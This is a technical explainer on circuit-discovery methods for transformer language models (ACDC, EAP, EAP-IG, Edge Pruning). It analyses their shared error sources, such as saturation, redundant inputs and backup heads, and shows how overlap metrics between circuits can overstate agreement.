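ACDC reruns the model in every test, so its results contain no linearisation error. An edge that both EAP and EAP-IG miss because of a flat softmax can still appear in an ACDC circuit, which makes ACDC a better check on EAP than EAP-IG. But all three methods test or score edges one at a time, and all three depend on the prompt pairs, metric, graph and way of averaging that the researcher chooses beforehand. Each of these choices can make all three methods miss the same edge.

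### Choices made before the search

EAP and EAP-IG give a score of zero to an edge that carries the same value on both prompts. ACDC can't detect such an edge either, because it replaces the value with itself. Conmy and colleagues encountered this problem when they tested ACDC on two tiny transformers compiled from known programs, one of which reverses a list. Token positions are the same in both prompts, so ACDC couldn't find components that depend only on position, and they randomised the positional embeddings in the corrupted prompts to address this. Even so, the edge-level AUC was only 0.68 for one program and 0.20 for the other. When they replaced activations with zeros instead of corrupted values, ACDC recovered both circuits perfectly.

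Methods that need no corrupted prompt avoid this blind spot. The library by Seth and colleagues includes two, IBCircuit and CD-T.

A method can also miss edges because of its metric. The difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John" doesn't change if a component raises both by the same amount. KL divergence can change in that case, so using it for ACDC and logit difference for EAP keeps the two methods from sharing this error.

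With logit difference, ACDC also discards edges whose removal improves the metric, whereas EAP can keep them because it ranks edges by absolute score. The manual IOI circuit includes negative name-mover heads, which lower the logit of the correct name. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC never recovered these heads with logit difference. With KL divergence, it recovered them only at very small thresholds, along with many heads that the manual analysis had not documented.

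The choice of graph also limits both ACDC and EAP. Earlier researchers analysed by hand how a four-layer model completes a Python function's docstring, and found that one attention head does different jobs at two token positions. In a graph with one node per head, ACDC can't separate the two jobs, and neither can EAP as usually implemented. Averaging over prompts can also hide effects that cancel between prompts, but ACDC shares less of this problem when it uses KL divergence, which limits the cancellation.

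### Two inputs that can replace each other

Testing edges one at a time fails when one edge can compensate for another. Suppose two edges carry values a and b, and the metric is f = min(1, a + b). Both values are 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The metric falls from 1 to 0 between the prompts, so a and b together account for all of the behaviour.

Patching a alone gives min(1, 0 + 1) = 1, so the output does not change, and the same is true for b. EAP also gives zero for each input, because a + b = 2 on the clean prompt, where the function is flat. EAP and single-edge patching (activation patching of each edge with the rest of the model intact) therefore both score the two inputs as unimportant. EAP has made no linearisation error, since both patching effects are zero, so a more accurate gradient method would not help.

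ACDC removes whichever input it tests first, because f stays at 1. With that input held at 0, removing the other would lower f to 0, so ACDC keeps it. The resulting circuit works, but it contains only one of two equally important inputs, and nothing in it shows that the other exists.

EAP-IG moves both inputs together. When both equal t, f = min(1, 2t), and the slope of f with respect to each input is 1 until t reaches 0.5 and 0 after that. The average slope is 0.5, so each input scores −0.5, and the two scores add up to the full change of −1. With five steps, the slope is 1 at two of the five blends, so each input scores −0.4.

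| Method | Score or test result for a | Score or test result for b | What it selects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-edge patching | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP | 0 | 0 | Neither |
| EAP-IG, unlimited steps | −0.5 | −0.5 | Both, if the cut-off is below 0.5 |
| ACDC, testing a first | 0 | −1 | Only b |
| ACDC, testing b first | −1 | 0 | Only a |

EAP-IG loses its advantage when many inputs are interchangeable. With six, the function becomes flat once t passes one sixth. The first of the five blends is at t = 0.2, so every gradient is zero and all six inputs score zero, while ACDC still keeps one of them.

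Conmy and colleagues built this function into a one-layer transformer with two heads. ACDC kept one head. A gradient method that scores whole components, and is nearly the same as attribution patching, kept neither. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) repeated the test with EAP, which also found neither. Its authors, Chen, Yang and colleagues, call this arrangement an OR gate. They distinguish it from an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and an ADDER gate, whose inputs contribute separately.

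Denoising finds both inputs of an OR gate, and here the gradient on the corrupted run does too, because it is 1 for each input. Chen and colleagues therefore run each method in both directions and add the results. With ACDC, the combined circuits for GPT-2 small were about as faithful as the noising circuits, and with EAP they were clearly more faithful. Removing the combined circuits from the model also did more damage, which suggests they contained more of the redundant edges.

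### Backup heads and self-repair

Real models contain components that can replace one another. When Chen and colleagues matched ACDC's OR gates on IOI to the manual circuit, nearly every gate received its inputs from heads with the same function. For example, several induction heads, which look for earlier occurrences of a token, fed the same later head. Chen and colleagues defined OR edges as those found by denoising but not by noising. This definition may misclassify some edges, but it doesn't require the inputs to share a function.

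Models can also compensate after an intervention. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) showed that ablating one attention layer caused another to partly compensate, even in models trained without dropout, which switches off components at random during training. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured this for single heads in Pythia-1B on a million tokens. It compared each head's direct effect on the correct token's logit with how far that logit fell when the head's output was replaced. For many heads in later layers, the logit fell by less than the direct effect. The repair was imperfect, so patching such a head usually has a small effect rather than none.

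These experiments replaced whole heads or layers. Patching one edge triggers less compensation if the backup head still receives the clean value through another edge. Suppose main head m sends 1 to the output on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. A backup head contributes 0.9 × s × (1 − m), where s is its own signal from the prompt, also 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The backup head therefore contributes nothing while m is 1. The main head m depends only on an earlier node u.

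Patching the edge from u to m sets m to 0, but the backup contributes 0.9, so the metric falls by only 0.1. EAP also gives 0.1, because the gradient with respect to m is 1 − 0.9. Both scores greatly understate how much the model relies on this edge when the backup is inactive. EAP-IG with five steps gives 0.46, because the backup's signal is weaker on blended prompts.

ACDC starts at the output. Removing the edge from m to the output lowers the metric by the full 1, because the backup still receives m's clean value and stays inactive, so ACDC keeps that edge. ACDC drops the edge from the backup to the output because removing it doesn't change the metric. When ACDC later tests the edge from u to m, the backup can no longer affect the output, so the metric falls by 1. ACDC therefore finds an edge that both EAP and single-edge patching score at 0.1.

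This protection isn't guaranteed. If the backup contributes more than the threshold on clean prompts, ACDC keeps the backup's edge to the output, and the compensation remains. If the graph treats each head as a single node, removing m activates the backup at once, and ACDC may keep the backup in place of the head the model normally uses.

### Threshold and order

ACDC's errors can accumulate because the threshold τ limits the damage from each removal but not the total. On the docstring task, Conmy and colleagues obtained a 258-edge circuit with τ = 0.005 and a 34-edge circuit with τ = 0.095. The KL divergence from the full model was 0.33 for the larger circuit, 66 times its threshold, and 1.2 for the smaller one, about 13 times its threshold.

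The order in which ACDC tests edges can matter even without redundancy. Suppose ten edges contribute equally to a shift in the output, and the KL divergence is the square of the share removed. Removing one edge gives 0.01, removing two gives 0.04 and removing three gives 0.09, so the successive increases are 0.01, 0.03 and 0.05. With τ = 0.04, ACDC removes the first two edges it tests and keeps the other eight, although all ten are equally important. Patching each edge on its own gives 0.01, so the same cut-off would discard all ten.

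Conmy and colleagues normally test later layers first and, within a layer, higher-numbered heads first. They got better results on an induction task, in which a small model continues a repeated sequence, by testing lower-numbered heads first. *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models* (2024) also reports that the testing order, whether reverse, random or by index, significantly affects how well ACDC identifies circuits.

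Later work suggests that some of this variation is harmless. Makou and colleagues ran ACDC three times for each frequency band of their copying task, and the circuits differed even within a band but worked equally well. They attribute this to redundant edges, any one of which the model can do without, and suggest keeping only the edges that most runs select. This makes the circuit more stable but can exclude a whole group of redundant edges. For example, if three edges are interchangeable and each survives in a third of the runs, all three are dropped.

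Chen and colleagues compared 30 circuits from different random seeds, with and without denoising. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, adding denoising lowered the average number of differing edges between two circuits by about 22 for ACDC and about 5 for EAP. This fits the OR-gate example, where ACDC's choice depends on order and EAP consistently leaves out both inputs. EAP's greater repeatability therefore doesn't show that it found more of the circuit.

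*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) found several high-quality circuits for the same task with ACDC, with EAP and with Edge Pruning, a method that learns by gradient descent which edges to keep. The overlap between circuits was small and highly variable. A difference between an EAP circuit and an ACDC circuit therefore doesn't necessarily mean that one of them is wrong.

### How EAP compared with manual circuits

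Syed and colleagues made the first direct comparison of EAP and ACDC in 2023, using IOI, year completion and the documentation-string task. They treated the manual circuit for each task as correct. For every cut-off, they plotted the share of manual-circuit edges that a method recovered against the share of other edges that it wrongly included. The area under this ROC curve is the AUC. EAP had the largest AUC on two of the three tasks and the highest average, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest AUC on the third task.

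Syed and colleagues then checked how well EAP estimates patching effects. They used the documentation-string task because its model is small enough to patch every edge. The scores from attribution patching and activation patching had an R² of only 0.27 (a correlation of 0.52). The fitted line had a slope of 0.531, from which they concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two.

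The slope doesn't support that conclusion by itself. In ordinary least squares, the slope for predicting one variable from another times the slope for the reverse prediction equals R². The reverse slope here is 0.27/0.531 = 0.51, so the same reasoning would show that activation patching gives scores twice as large as EAP's. The two sets of scores have nearly the same spread, and both slopes are well below 1 because the correlation is weak.

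The evidence of overestimation is better for a few individual edges. Syed and colleagues took the outliers in the plot and moved each edge's activation gradually from its clean to its corrupted value. The metric rose steeply at first and then levelled off, so a straight line with the initial slope ended too high. For example, if the curve were λ − 0.5λ², where λ goes from 0 to 1, EAP would predict a change of 1 when the true change is 0.5. With saturation at the clean prompt, the curve instead starts flat and then steepens, so EAP underestimates the change.

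The outliers Syed and colleagues examined all started at the embeddings. They suggest that a weighted average of two embeddings is an abnormal input for the model. Patching these edges can also replace all or most of a component's input, which makes a linear approximation risky. Syed and colleagues chose the edges for their large errors, so the curves don't show that EAP usually overestimates.

EAP can still match manual circuits well, because an ROC curve depends only on whether circuit edges rank above the others. Errors that reorder edges only within the circuit, or only among the thousands outside it, don't change the curve. On IOI, only six edges outside the manual circuit had scores beyond ±0.25.

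Unlike the researchers who built the manual circuits, ACDC looks for a small set of edges that preserves the output, so it can drop all but one of several interchangeable heads. The manual IOI circuit has 26 heads in functional groups. To turn it into edges, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in each group to every head in the groups it feeds, which gave 1,041 edges. Each redundant edge that ACDC drops counts as a miss against this reference. EAP also misses fully redundant edges, but when the redundancy is partial, it can give all the heads in a group similar scores.

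The metric also affects the comparison. In Conmy and colleagues' tests on IOI, ACDC's edge-level AUC was 0.869 with KL divergence and 0.589 with logit difference. Their gradient score for whole components reached 0.836 with logit difference, so a gradient method could already beat ACDC on that metric before EAP existed.

The manual IOI circuit is an imperfect reference. Run on its own, it has a logit difference of 3.24, against 4.11 for the full model on the same prompts, and Conmy and colleagues warn that such circuits probably include unnecessary edges and lack important ones. Researchers also found these circuits largely by patching with similar prompts. If an edge carries the same value on the clean and corrupted prompts, it's likely to be missing from the manual circuit too, and the ROC comparison then can't show that a method missed it.

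### When one method starts from another's output

ACDC and the gradient methods can give different results when run separately. When Seth and colleagues compared the 15 highest-ranked components from each method with 15 heads from the manual IOI circuit, EAP and EAP-IG each recovered nine of the heads, and ACDC recovered two. This is weak evidence against ACDC, because they had to convert its edges into a fixed number of components, and they attribute its poor result to that conversion.

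This independence disappears if EAP chooses which edges ACDC can search. Syed and colleagues ran EAP on the documentation-string task and then ran ACDC on the edges that EAP had kept. The combination matched the manual circuit better than EAP alone, and they recommended it for future work. It's a sensible way to save computation, but the final circuit can only contain edges that EAP kept, so its agreement with EAP's larger circuit is guaranteed.

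When ACDC runs on a graph that EAP has already pruned, it can remove EAP's false positives but can't recover its false negatives. In the example with f = min(1, a + b), EAP scores both inputs at zero and may discard both. ACDC would have kept one of them if it had searched the full graph, but it can't restore either once EAP has discarded them. Both inputs then have their corrupted values, so f is 0 and faithfulness is low. If other edges can compensate for a missing edge, however, its loss might not lower faithfulness at all.

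A more recent pipeline uses Edge Pruning for the second step. In *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework*, Gu, Nair and colleagues (2025) narrowed the search with a low EAP cut-off, then trained a mask to select which edges to keep. They compared the three approaches on IOI in GPT-2 small, with about 94 per cent of edges removed.

| Method | Accuracy | Logit difference | Time in seconds |
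|---|---|---|---|
| EAP alone | 0.698 | 3.13 | 4 |
| Edge Pruning alone | 0.772 | 3.48 | 2,921 |
| EAP, then Edge Pruning | 0.759 | 3.42 | 1,579 |

Combining EAP with Edge Pruning took 46 per cent less time than Edge Pruning alone and gave nearly the same results. It also kept four S-inhibition heads, which stop the model from predicting the repeated name. EAP alone failed to recover all four at high sparsity because it gave them low scores. The combined method kept them only because its first cut-off was lenient. Gu and colleagues hadn't tuned that cut-off, and they tested only one task and one model.

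The paper leaves some doubt about how strictly EAP limits the second step. The main text describes masking low-scoring edges, while an appendix describes using the EAP scores to set the mask's initial values. If training can change those values freely, a low-scoring edge starts at a disadvantage but may still end up in the circuit. In either case, the final circuit depends on EAP's scores, so it can't serve as an independent check on them. An independent check would require running the second method on the full graph without EAP's scores.

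### Error sources by method

The table applies when all four methods use noising, the same prompt pairs and the same graph, and when ACDC uses KL divergence while the others use a task metric such as logit difference.

| Source of error | EAP | EAP-IG | Single-edge patching | ACDC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saturated attention | Score can fall almost to zero | Smaller error, often in the same direction | None | None |
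| Gradient through layer normalisation | Largest for early edges | Smaller for early edges, can be larger for small ones | None | None |
| Gradient errors on cancelling paths | Can hide edges into a node | Can hide the same edges | None | None |
| Other components changing with the blend | None | Distorts scores of interacting edges | None | None |
| Same value on both prompts | Scores zero | Scores zero | No effect | Removes the edge |
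| Effect that the task metric doesn't register | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | May detect it through KL divergence |
| Opposite effects at different token positions | Cancel in the usual sum | Cancel in the usual sum | Can cancel if one patch covers all positions | Can cancel in the same way |
| Opposite effects on different prompts | Cancel in a signed average | Cancel in a signed average | Cancel in a signed average | Mostly avoided |
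| Interchangeable inputs | Misses all | Splits the effect, or misses all if there are many | Misses all | Keeps one |
| Backup head that replaces a failed one | Scores edges into the main head too low | Smaller error in the same direction | Scores edges into the main head too low | Avoided if it has already cut off the backup |
| Order of tests and earlier removals | None | None | None | Can change which edges remain |

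## Measuring agreement and seeing how shared errors inflate it

Each error that two methods share makes their circuits more alike. The increase depends partly on the measure of agreement, because the common measures can give very different values for the same two lists of scores.

### What each measure leaves out

Pearson correlation compares the scores and is high when one method's scores are roughly a constant multiple of the other's. Rank correlation compares only how the methods order the edges. The overlap of the top n edges is the number in both methods' top-n lists, divided by n. Intersection over union (IoU), also known as the Jaccard index, is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one.

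Suppose two methods give the same ten edges of GPT-2 small a score of 1, and their scores for the other 32,481 edges are unrelated noise with a standard deviation of 0.01.

| Measure | Value for the two invented methods |
|---|---|
| Pearson correlation of scores | 0.75 |
| Rank correlation of absolute scores | 0.001 |
| Overlap of the top 10 edges | 1.00 |
| Overlap of the top 500 edges | 0.03 |
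| IoU of the top 500 edges | 0.02 |

Pearson correlation is high because it depends on squared scores, and the ten large edges contribute three times as much to their sum as all the other edges together. It is therefore a poor measure of agreement on edges near a circuit's cut-off. Rank correlation has the opposite weakness because it depends almost entirely on thousands of edges that no circuit would include.

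The overlap of the top n edges measures agreement on the edges that could enter a circuit, but it depends on n. When n is 500, an edge that one method ranks 500th and the other 501st counts as a complete disagreement. If the methods rank edges by absolute score, the overlap also ignores sign, so an edge can count as shared even if it strengthens the behaviour according to one method and weakens it according to the other.

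IoU gives lower numbers than overlap for the same circuits. If two circuits of equal size share 80 per cent of their edges, their IoU is 0.67. IoU also falls when the sizes differ. If a circuit of 100 edges lies entirely inside one of 500, their IoU is 0.2. It's best to compare circuits of equal size, or to report what share of the smaller circuit's edges the larger one contains.

### How much overlap to expect by chance

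Two random sets of n edges from a graph with N edges share n²/N edges on average. For 500 edges out of 32,491, that is about 8, an IoU of 0.008. To test whether an overlap exceeds chance, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution, which describes random draws without replacement. Its standard deviation here is 2.7, so 20 shared edges would be highly significant, even though 480 of each circuit's 500 edges would be missing from the other.

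For nodes, the chance level is much higher. GPT-2 small has 158 nodes, counting the embedding and the final output. Two random sets of 100 nodes share 63 on average, which gives an IoU of 0.46.

Random edges are also too weak a baseline, because discovery methods don't choose uniformly. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, produced 330 circuits for the year-completion task in GPT-2 small, varying the prompts, the scoring method and other settings. Only 464 of the 32,491 edges appeared in any of the circuits, and the edge from the second-to-last MLP to the output appeared in more than 90 per cent. Two random sets of 20 edges share 0.9 edges on average if drawn from those 464, but only 0.01 if drawn from the whole graph. The overlap is high whether the 464 are the edges that matter or the edges that this family of methods tends to favour.

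The overlap between circuits for different tasks is a more demanding baseline. In GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues found that the edge IoU between tasks was often between 0.05 and 0.15, while the node IoU was at least about 0.25. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* reported the between-task IoU of 0.56 mentioned earlier for EAP-IG circuits of whole heads and MLPs in larger models.

A preference for one type of component can produce numbers like these. In the paper's two Gemma 2 models, MLPs made up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the EAP-IG circuits. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, 26 of which are MLPs, so a circuit made of the top 10 per cent has 23 components. If a method chose 23 MLPs at random, any two of its circuits would share at least 20 components, for an IoU of at least 0.77. The same minimum would apply to circuits from two different methods that both chose only MLPs, whatever the task.

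### A shared error in the scores

A simple model shows how a shared error can raise agreement while making both methods less accurate. Let t be an edge's patching effect, s an error that both methods make, and e₁ and e₂ the errors that each makes on its own:

score₁ = t + s + e₁

score₂ = t + s + e₂

Assume that the four terms are uncorrelated across edges, and write T, S and E for the variances of the true effect, the shared error and each method's own error. Then

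correlation between the methods = (T + S) / (T + S + E)

correlation of either method with the truth = √(T / (T + S + E))

The variances in the table are invented to illustrate the model.

| T | S | E | Correlation between the methods | Correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.41 |

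Without a shared error, the methods' scores correlate at 0.83 with each other and at 0.91 with the true effect. Adding a shared error as large as the true effect raises the correlation between the methods to 0.91 and lowers their correlation with the true effect to 0.67. A researcher who sees only the two lists of scores would conclude that the methods had become more reliable.

If each method's own error is only noise from the choice of prompts, using ten times as many prompts cuts its variance from 0.2 to 0.02. Agreement between the methods then rises to 0.99, but their correlation with the truth barely improves because the shared error hasn't changed. That correlation can't exceed 0.71, however many prompts are added.

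In the last row, the methods agree poorly because each method's own error is large, but the shared error is as large as before. Low agreement is therefore not evidence that the methods' errors are independent.

Running both methods on the same prompts turns some of the noise into shared error. If an edge happens to matter more on those prompts than on the task in general, both methods will score it too high. Using a separate set of prompts for each method prevents this, although it lowers the agreement.

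The two lists alone don't determine how much of their common variance is true effect. Measuring each method's correlation with real patching, for example on a sample of edges, supplies what is missing. If those correlations are r₁ and r₂ and the methods correlate at ρ with each other, then

T / (T + S) = r₁r₂ / ρ

In the second row of the table, this is 0.67 × 0.67 / 0.91 ≈ 0.5, so about half of what the methods have in common is error.

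### Edges that both methods miss

The model assumes that errors are unrelated to true effects, but errors from saturation are not. A saturated gradient can make the estimate miss almost all of an edge's effect, so the error is larger for edges that matter more. Counting missed edges is easier for false negatives like these.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 edges matter and each method finds 80 of them, with no false positives. If the misses are independent, each method misses a fifth of the 20 edges that the other misses, so both miss the same 4. If the methods share a cause of error, they might both miss the same 18, and each miss only 2 others.

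| | Independent misses | 18 shared misses |
|---|---|---|
| Edges that both methods miss | 4 | 18 |
| Edges that both methods find | 64 | 78 |
| Edges that at least one method finds | 96 | 82 |
| IoU of the two circuits | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Capture–recapture estimate of the total | 100 | 82 |

The last row uses a technique that ecologists developed for counting animals. They catch some fish, tag and release them, then make a second catch. If 80 per cent of the second catch has tags, the first catch probably included about 80 per cent of the fish in the lake. Treating each method as a catch gives

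estimated total = (edges found by method 1 × edges found by method 2) / edges found by both

With independent misses, this gives 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, which is correct. With 18 shared misses, it gives 80 × 80 / 78 ≈ 82. Together, the two methods have found 82 edges, so the calculation suggests that none are missing, when 18 are. Each method is as accurate as before, but the higher overlap makes both circuits look nearly complete.

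Even if the methods share no flaw, the estimate can be too low because some edges are easier to find than others. If both methods always find 50 strong edges and each has a 60 per cent chance of finding any of 50 weak ones, they still find 80 each, but have 68 in common. The estimate is then 94, when the true total is 100.

False positives push the estimate the other way. Suppose two circuits of 100 edges each contain 80 real edges and 20 unnecessary ones that the other lacks. If they miss real edges independently and share 64, the formula gives 100 × 100 / 64 = 156. A capture–recapture estimate from two circuits is hard to interpret until one removes the false positives by patching. After that, it is better to treat it as a rough lower bound.

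### High overlap with low faithfulness

Two circuits can share most of their nodes and still behave very differently. Hanna and colleagues looked for the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90 per cent of the nodes in a manual circuit. Its faithfulness was 0 per cent for IOI and 51 per cent for year completion. A circuit can meet the 90 per cent threshold without the edges that connect those nodes in the right way, because the threshold applies only to nodes.

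Counting edges doesn't solve the problem, because overlap weights every edge equally. On subject–verb agreement, EAP's circuits were unfaithful, probably because they lacked the edge from the embedding to the first MLP. Yet Hanna and colleagues found that at around 250 edges, the EAP circuit had higher node and edge overlap with the circuit from real patching than the faithful EAP-IG circuit did. One edge out of 250 changes the overlap by only 0.4 percentage points.

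They suggest weighting edges by their scores when comparing circuits. This would help if one method scored the important edge highly and the other missed it. It wouldn't help with a shared false negative, because the weight would come from the same scores that are too low.

Measuring overlap can also miss disagreements between automatic methods. Makou and colleagues ran EAP-IG on their copying task and kept the same number of edges as ACDC had. Accuracy is the share of test prompts on which the circuit copies the right token.

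| Model | IoU of the ACDC and EAP-IG circuits | Accuracy of the ACDC circuit | Accuracy of the EAP-IG circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.60 | 42% | 24% |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 92% | 15% |
| Pythia-410M | 0.32 | 96% | 9% |
| Pythia-1B | 0.36 | 93% | 6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.28 | 88% | 2% |

In Pythia-1.4B, an IoU of 0.28 means that the circuits share about 44 per cent of their edges. That IoU is about twenty times what would be expected by chance, yet one circuit performs the task and the other almost never does. EAP-IG needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges to recover half of the full model's accuracy. The researchers note that ranking edges independently can produce disconnected circuits, so some of the gap may come from how they selected edges rather than from the scores.

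Overlap is more useful when it is very high or very low. When Hanna and colleagues ran each task's circuit on the other tasks, its faithfulness correlated with node overlap (0.86) and edge overlap (0.83), but overlap in the middle of the range predicted little. For example, the circuits for naming capitals' countries and for naming categories had a node IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capitals task, while the capitals circuit had only 0.2 on the category task. A symmetric measure such as IoU gives one value for the pair, so it can't predict both results.

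### How much circuits vary between runs

Agreement between two methods is hard to judge without knowing how consistent each method's own results are. Méloux and colleagues studied this consistency for EAP-IG by bootstrapping, or drawing new samples of prompts, with replacement, from the original set. They reran EAP-IG on 100 such samples for each of several model-task combinations, using GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

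The mean IoU between circuits was 0.561. They tentatively propose 0.8 as a minimum for calling a circuit stable. Of the eight combinations in their bootstrap results, only subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small reached it, scoring 1.00 with a circuit of just one edge. Without that case, the mean falls to 0.50.

They also measured the exact patching effect of every edge in GPT-2 small on individual prompts to find where the variation came from. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was often about half its mean, while for EAP scores it often exceeded the mean. So edges matter more on some prompts than on others, and the gradient adds further noise. When the standard deviation equals the mean, an average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 10 per cent of the mean, which can easily reorder edges near a cut-off.

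EAP's average scores were also generally lower than the exact effects. Using more prompts reduces the noise but not this bias, which other gradient methods may share. The paper doesn't identify the cause, but saturation would make the scores too low.

Closely related methods sometimes returned circuits with almost no overlap. On IOI in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a six-edge circuit from EAP-IG and a nine-edge circuit from the average of the clean and corrupted gradients shared only one edge (IoU 0.071). Both circuits were too small to work well, as their answers differed from the full model's on 69 per cent of prompts. On subject–verb agreement in the same model, the circuits had 16 to 25 edges, and each had an IoU of at least 0.53 with the most typical one.

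When Makou and colleagues ran ACDC repeatedly, the mean IoU between circuits from the same frequency band fell from 0.80 in Pythia-70M to 0.39 in Pythia-1.4B. In each of the five models, the IoU between ACDC and EAP-IG was 71 to 75 per cent of the IoU between repeated ACDC runs. An IoU of 0.28 between the two methods therefore looks less like a serious conflict when repeated ACDC runs reach only 0.39 with each other.

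In Pythia-1.4B, only 21 to 27 per cent of edges appeared in all three runs for a band. Yet across the five models, circuits' accuracy on another run's prompts averaged 99 to 102 per cent of their accuracy on their own run's prompts.

The wording of the prompts can matter more than the sample. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, and they overlapped substantially within each group but hardly at all between groups. They conclude that the model uses different circuits for different templates. Given what Makou and colleagues found, one would want to run each group's circuits on the other's prompts before concluding that the mechanisms differ. By contrast, Méloux and colleagues obtained a mean IoU of 0.80 after paraphrasing the prompts for IOI and year completion, so the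 effect of wording varies with the task and the design.

High consistency across prompts doesn't show that a circuit is specific to its task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* extracted a circuit for each of 1,000 examples on six tasks in five models, keeping the top 10 per cent of heads and MLPs. With EAP-IG, the components that appeared in at least half of a task's circuits made up a median of 88.6 per cent of each example's circuit.

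Removing a task's own shared components lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing those of another task. In circuits of individual MLP neurons, the shared neurons made up a median of only 3.9 per cent of each example's circuit, but removing a task's own shared neurons lowered accuracy by 29.4 points more than removing another task's. Whole-component circuits were therefore repeatable largely because they contained components that every task needs.

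To separate disagreement between methods from instability, one can split the prompts into two halves and run both methods on each half. Let ρ₁₁ and ρ₂₂ be each method's correlation with itself across the halves, and ρ₁₂ the correlation between one method on one half and the other method on the other half. A standard correction from psychometrics estimates what the correlation between the methods would be without sampling noise:

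corrected correlation = ρ₁₂ / √(ρ₁₁ρ₂₂)

If the methods correlate at 0.60 with each other and at 0.65 and 0.62 with themselves, the corrected value is 0.95. Most of their disagreement then comes from the choice of prompts. A corrected value near 1 means the two methods measure nearly the same quantity, but that quantity may still include a shared error. Keeping only the edges that recur across runs also fails to remove errors that appear in every run.

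### The case for taking gradient scores at face value

Some practitioners report that gradient scores, particularly from integrated gradients, are almost identical to the scores from ablating each component in turn. If that is generally true, the shared error is small and two gradient methods agree mainly because both are accurate.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* provides part of the evidence. It plots scores from EAP with integrated gradients beside the actual effects of patching, for one model with 370 million parameters. It also reports a result that supports the same conclusion: removing a group of edges with very low scores reduced the model's accuracy only from 85.2 to 83.8 per cent.

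The plots are weak evidence about transformers. Mamba is a recurrent architecture without softmax attention, so it can't have the saturation error that affects queries and keys. The nodes in the comparison are whole layers, which gives 1,225 edges. The paper doesn't report a correlation between the two sets of values. The actual effects come from running ACDC on a graph that EAP had already reduced, so the comparison is poorly suited to finding edges that EAP wrongly discarded.

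Better support comes from the correlations above 0.8 that Hanna and colleagues found between EAP-IG scores and real patching in GPT-2 small. Two methods this accurate will often agree on the largest edges because both are right. But a correlation of this size is still compatible with many shared false negatives. In the earlier example, suppose each of the 100 real edges has an effect of 1 and all other edges have an effect of 0. A method that gives 20 of the real edges a score of 0 and scores every other edge correctly has a correlation of 0.89 with the true effects. This correlation is the same whether the other method misses the same 20 edges or different ones.

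The match also varies between tasks and models: for EAP on the documentation-string task, the correlation was only 0.52.

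## Estimating and correcting the error of a score

A correlation with real patching describes a method's accuracy over thousands of edges, but it can't show whether a particular score is wrong. Zhang and Wang try to find this out by estimating each score's linearisation error from the curvature of the model's response.

The leading part of the error is ½ δᵀHδ, the quadratic term that attribution patching drops from the Taylor expansion. The product δᵀHδ measures how quickly the slope changes in the direction of the patch. If H itself changes at a rate of at most L₃ along the patch, the rest of the error has a limit:

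|error − ½ δᵀHδ| ≤ L₃|δ|³ / 6

Adding the second-order term ½ δᵀHδ to the gradient estimate therefore leaves an error that shrinks with the cube of δ rather than its square. In the tanh example, the patching effect is 1.69 and the EAP score is 1.01. Adding the second-order term, 0.61, raises the score to 1.62 and removes about nine tenths of the error.

For an activation with 768 entries, H has 589,824, but the correction never needs the whole matrix. It needs only the vector Hδ, known as a Hessian-vector product (HVP):

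1. Compute the gradient of the metric and keep the record of how the model computed it.
2. Multiply the gradient by δ, which gives a single number.
3. Differentiate that number with respect to the activation, which gives Hδ.
4. Multiply by δ again and halve the result.

This takes one forward and two backward passes. In Zhang and Wang's timings, it took 2.8 to 2.9 times as long as ordinary attribution patching.

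### The reliability score

The same product also gives a warning sign. Zhang and Wang divide the second-order term by the gradient estimate, which they write as Δ̂:

reliability score = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

Despite the name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. The omitted curvature is small compared with the estimate when the score is near 0, and the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1. The score is close to the true relative error when the cubic remainder is small, but the two can differ greatly when the remainder is large.

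For a single attention weight a, the score has a simple form. The slope of the sigmoid is a(1 − a) and its second derivative is a(1 − a)(1 − 2a), so a patch that changes the attention logit by Δℓ has a reliability score of

|Δℓ| · |1 − 2a| / 2

In a saturated head, this is about half the change in the logit. In the example where the relative logit falls from 8 to −2, the score is 5.0, well above Zhang and Wang's cut-off of 0.3. The score correctly flags the edge but greatly understates the error, which is about 260 times the estimate.

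One correction step barely helps this edge, because at a relative logit of 8 the curvature is almost as small as the slope, and neither provides much information about the steep part of the curve.

For large patches like this one, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into K equal steps and apply the correction at the start of each:

Σₖ [gₖ · (δ/K) + ½ (δ/K)ᵀHₖ(δ/K)], for k = 1, …, K

gₖ and Hₖ are the gradient and second derivatives after k − 1 steps. The method, MS-HVP, takes 2K backward passes, and the upper bound on its error falls as 1/K². It changes only the component being scored, unlike EAP-IG, which uses a joint blend.

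| Relative logit, clean to corrupted | Real loss of attention | Gradient estimate | Reliability score | One correction step | Five correction steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to −2 | 0.880 | 0.0034 | 5.0 | 0.020 | 0.95 |
| 2 to −8 | 0.880 | 1.05 | 3.8 | 5.05 | 0.92 |
| 8 to −8 | 0.999 | 0.0054 | 8.0 | 0.048 | 0.95 |
| 1 to −1 | 0.462 | 0.393 | 0.46 | 0.575 | 0.467 |

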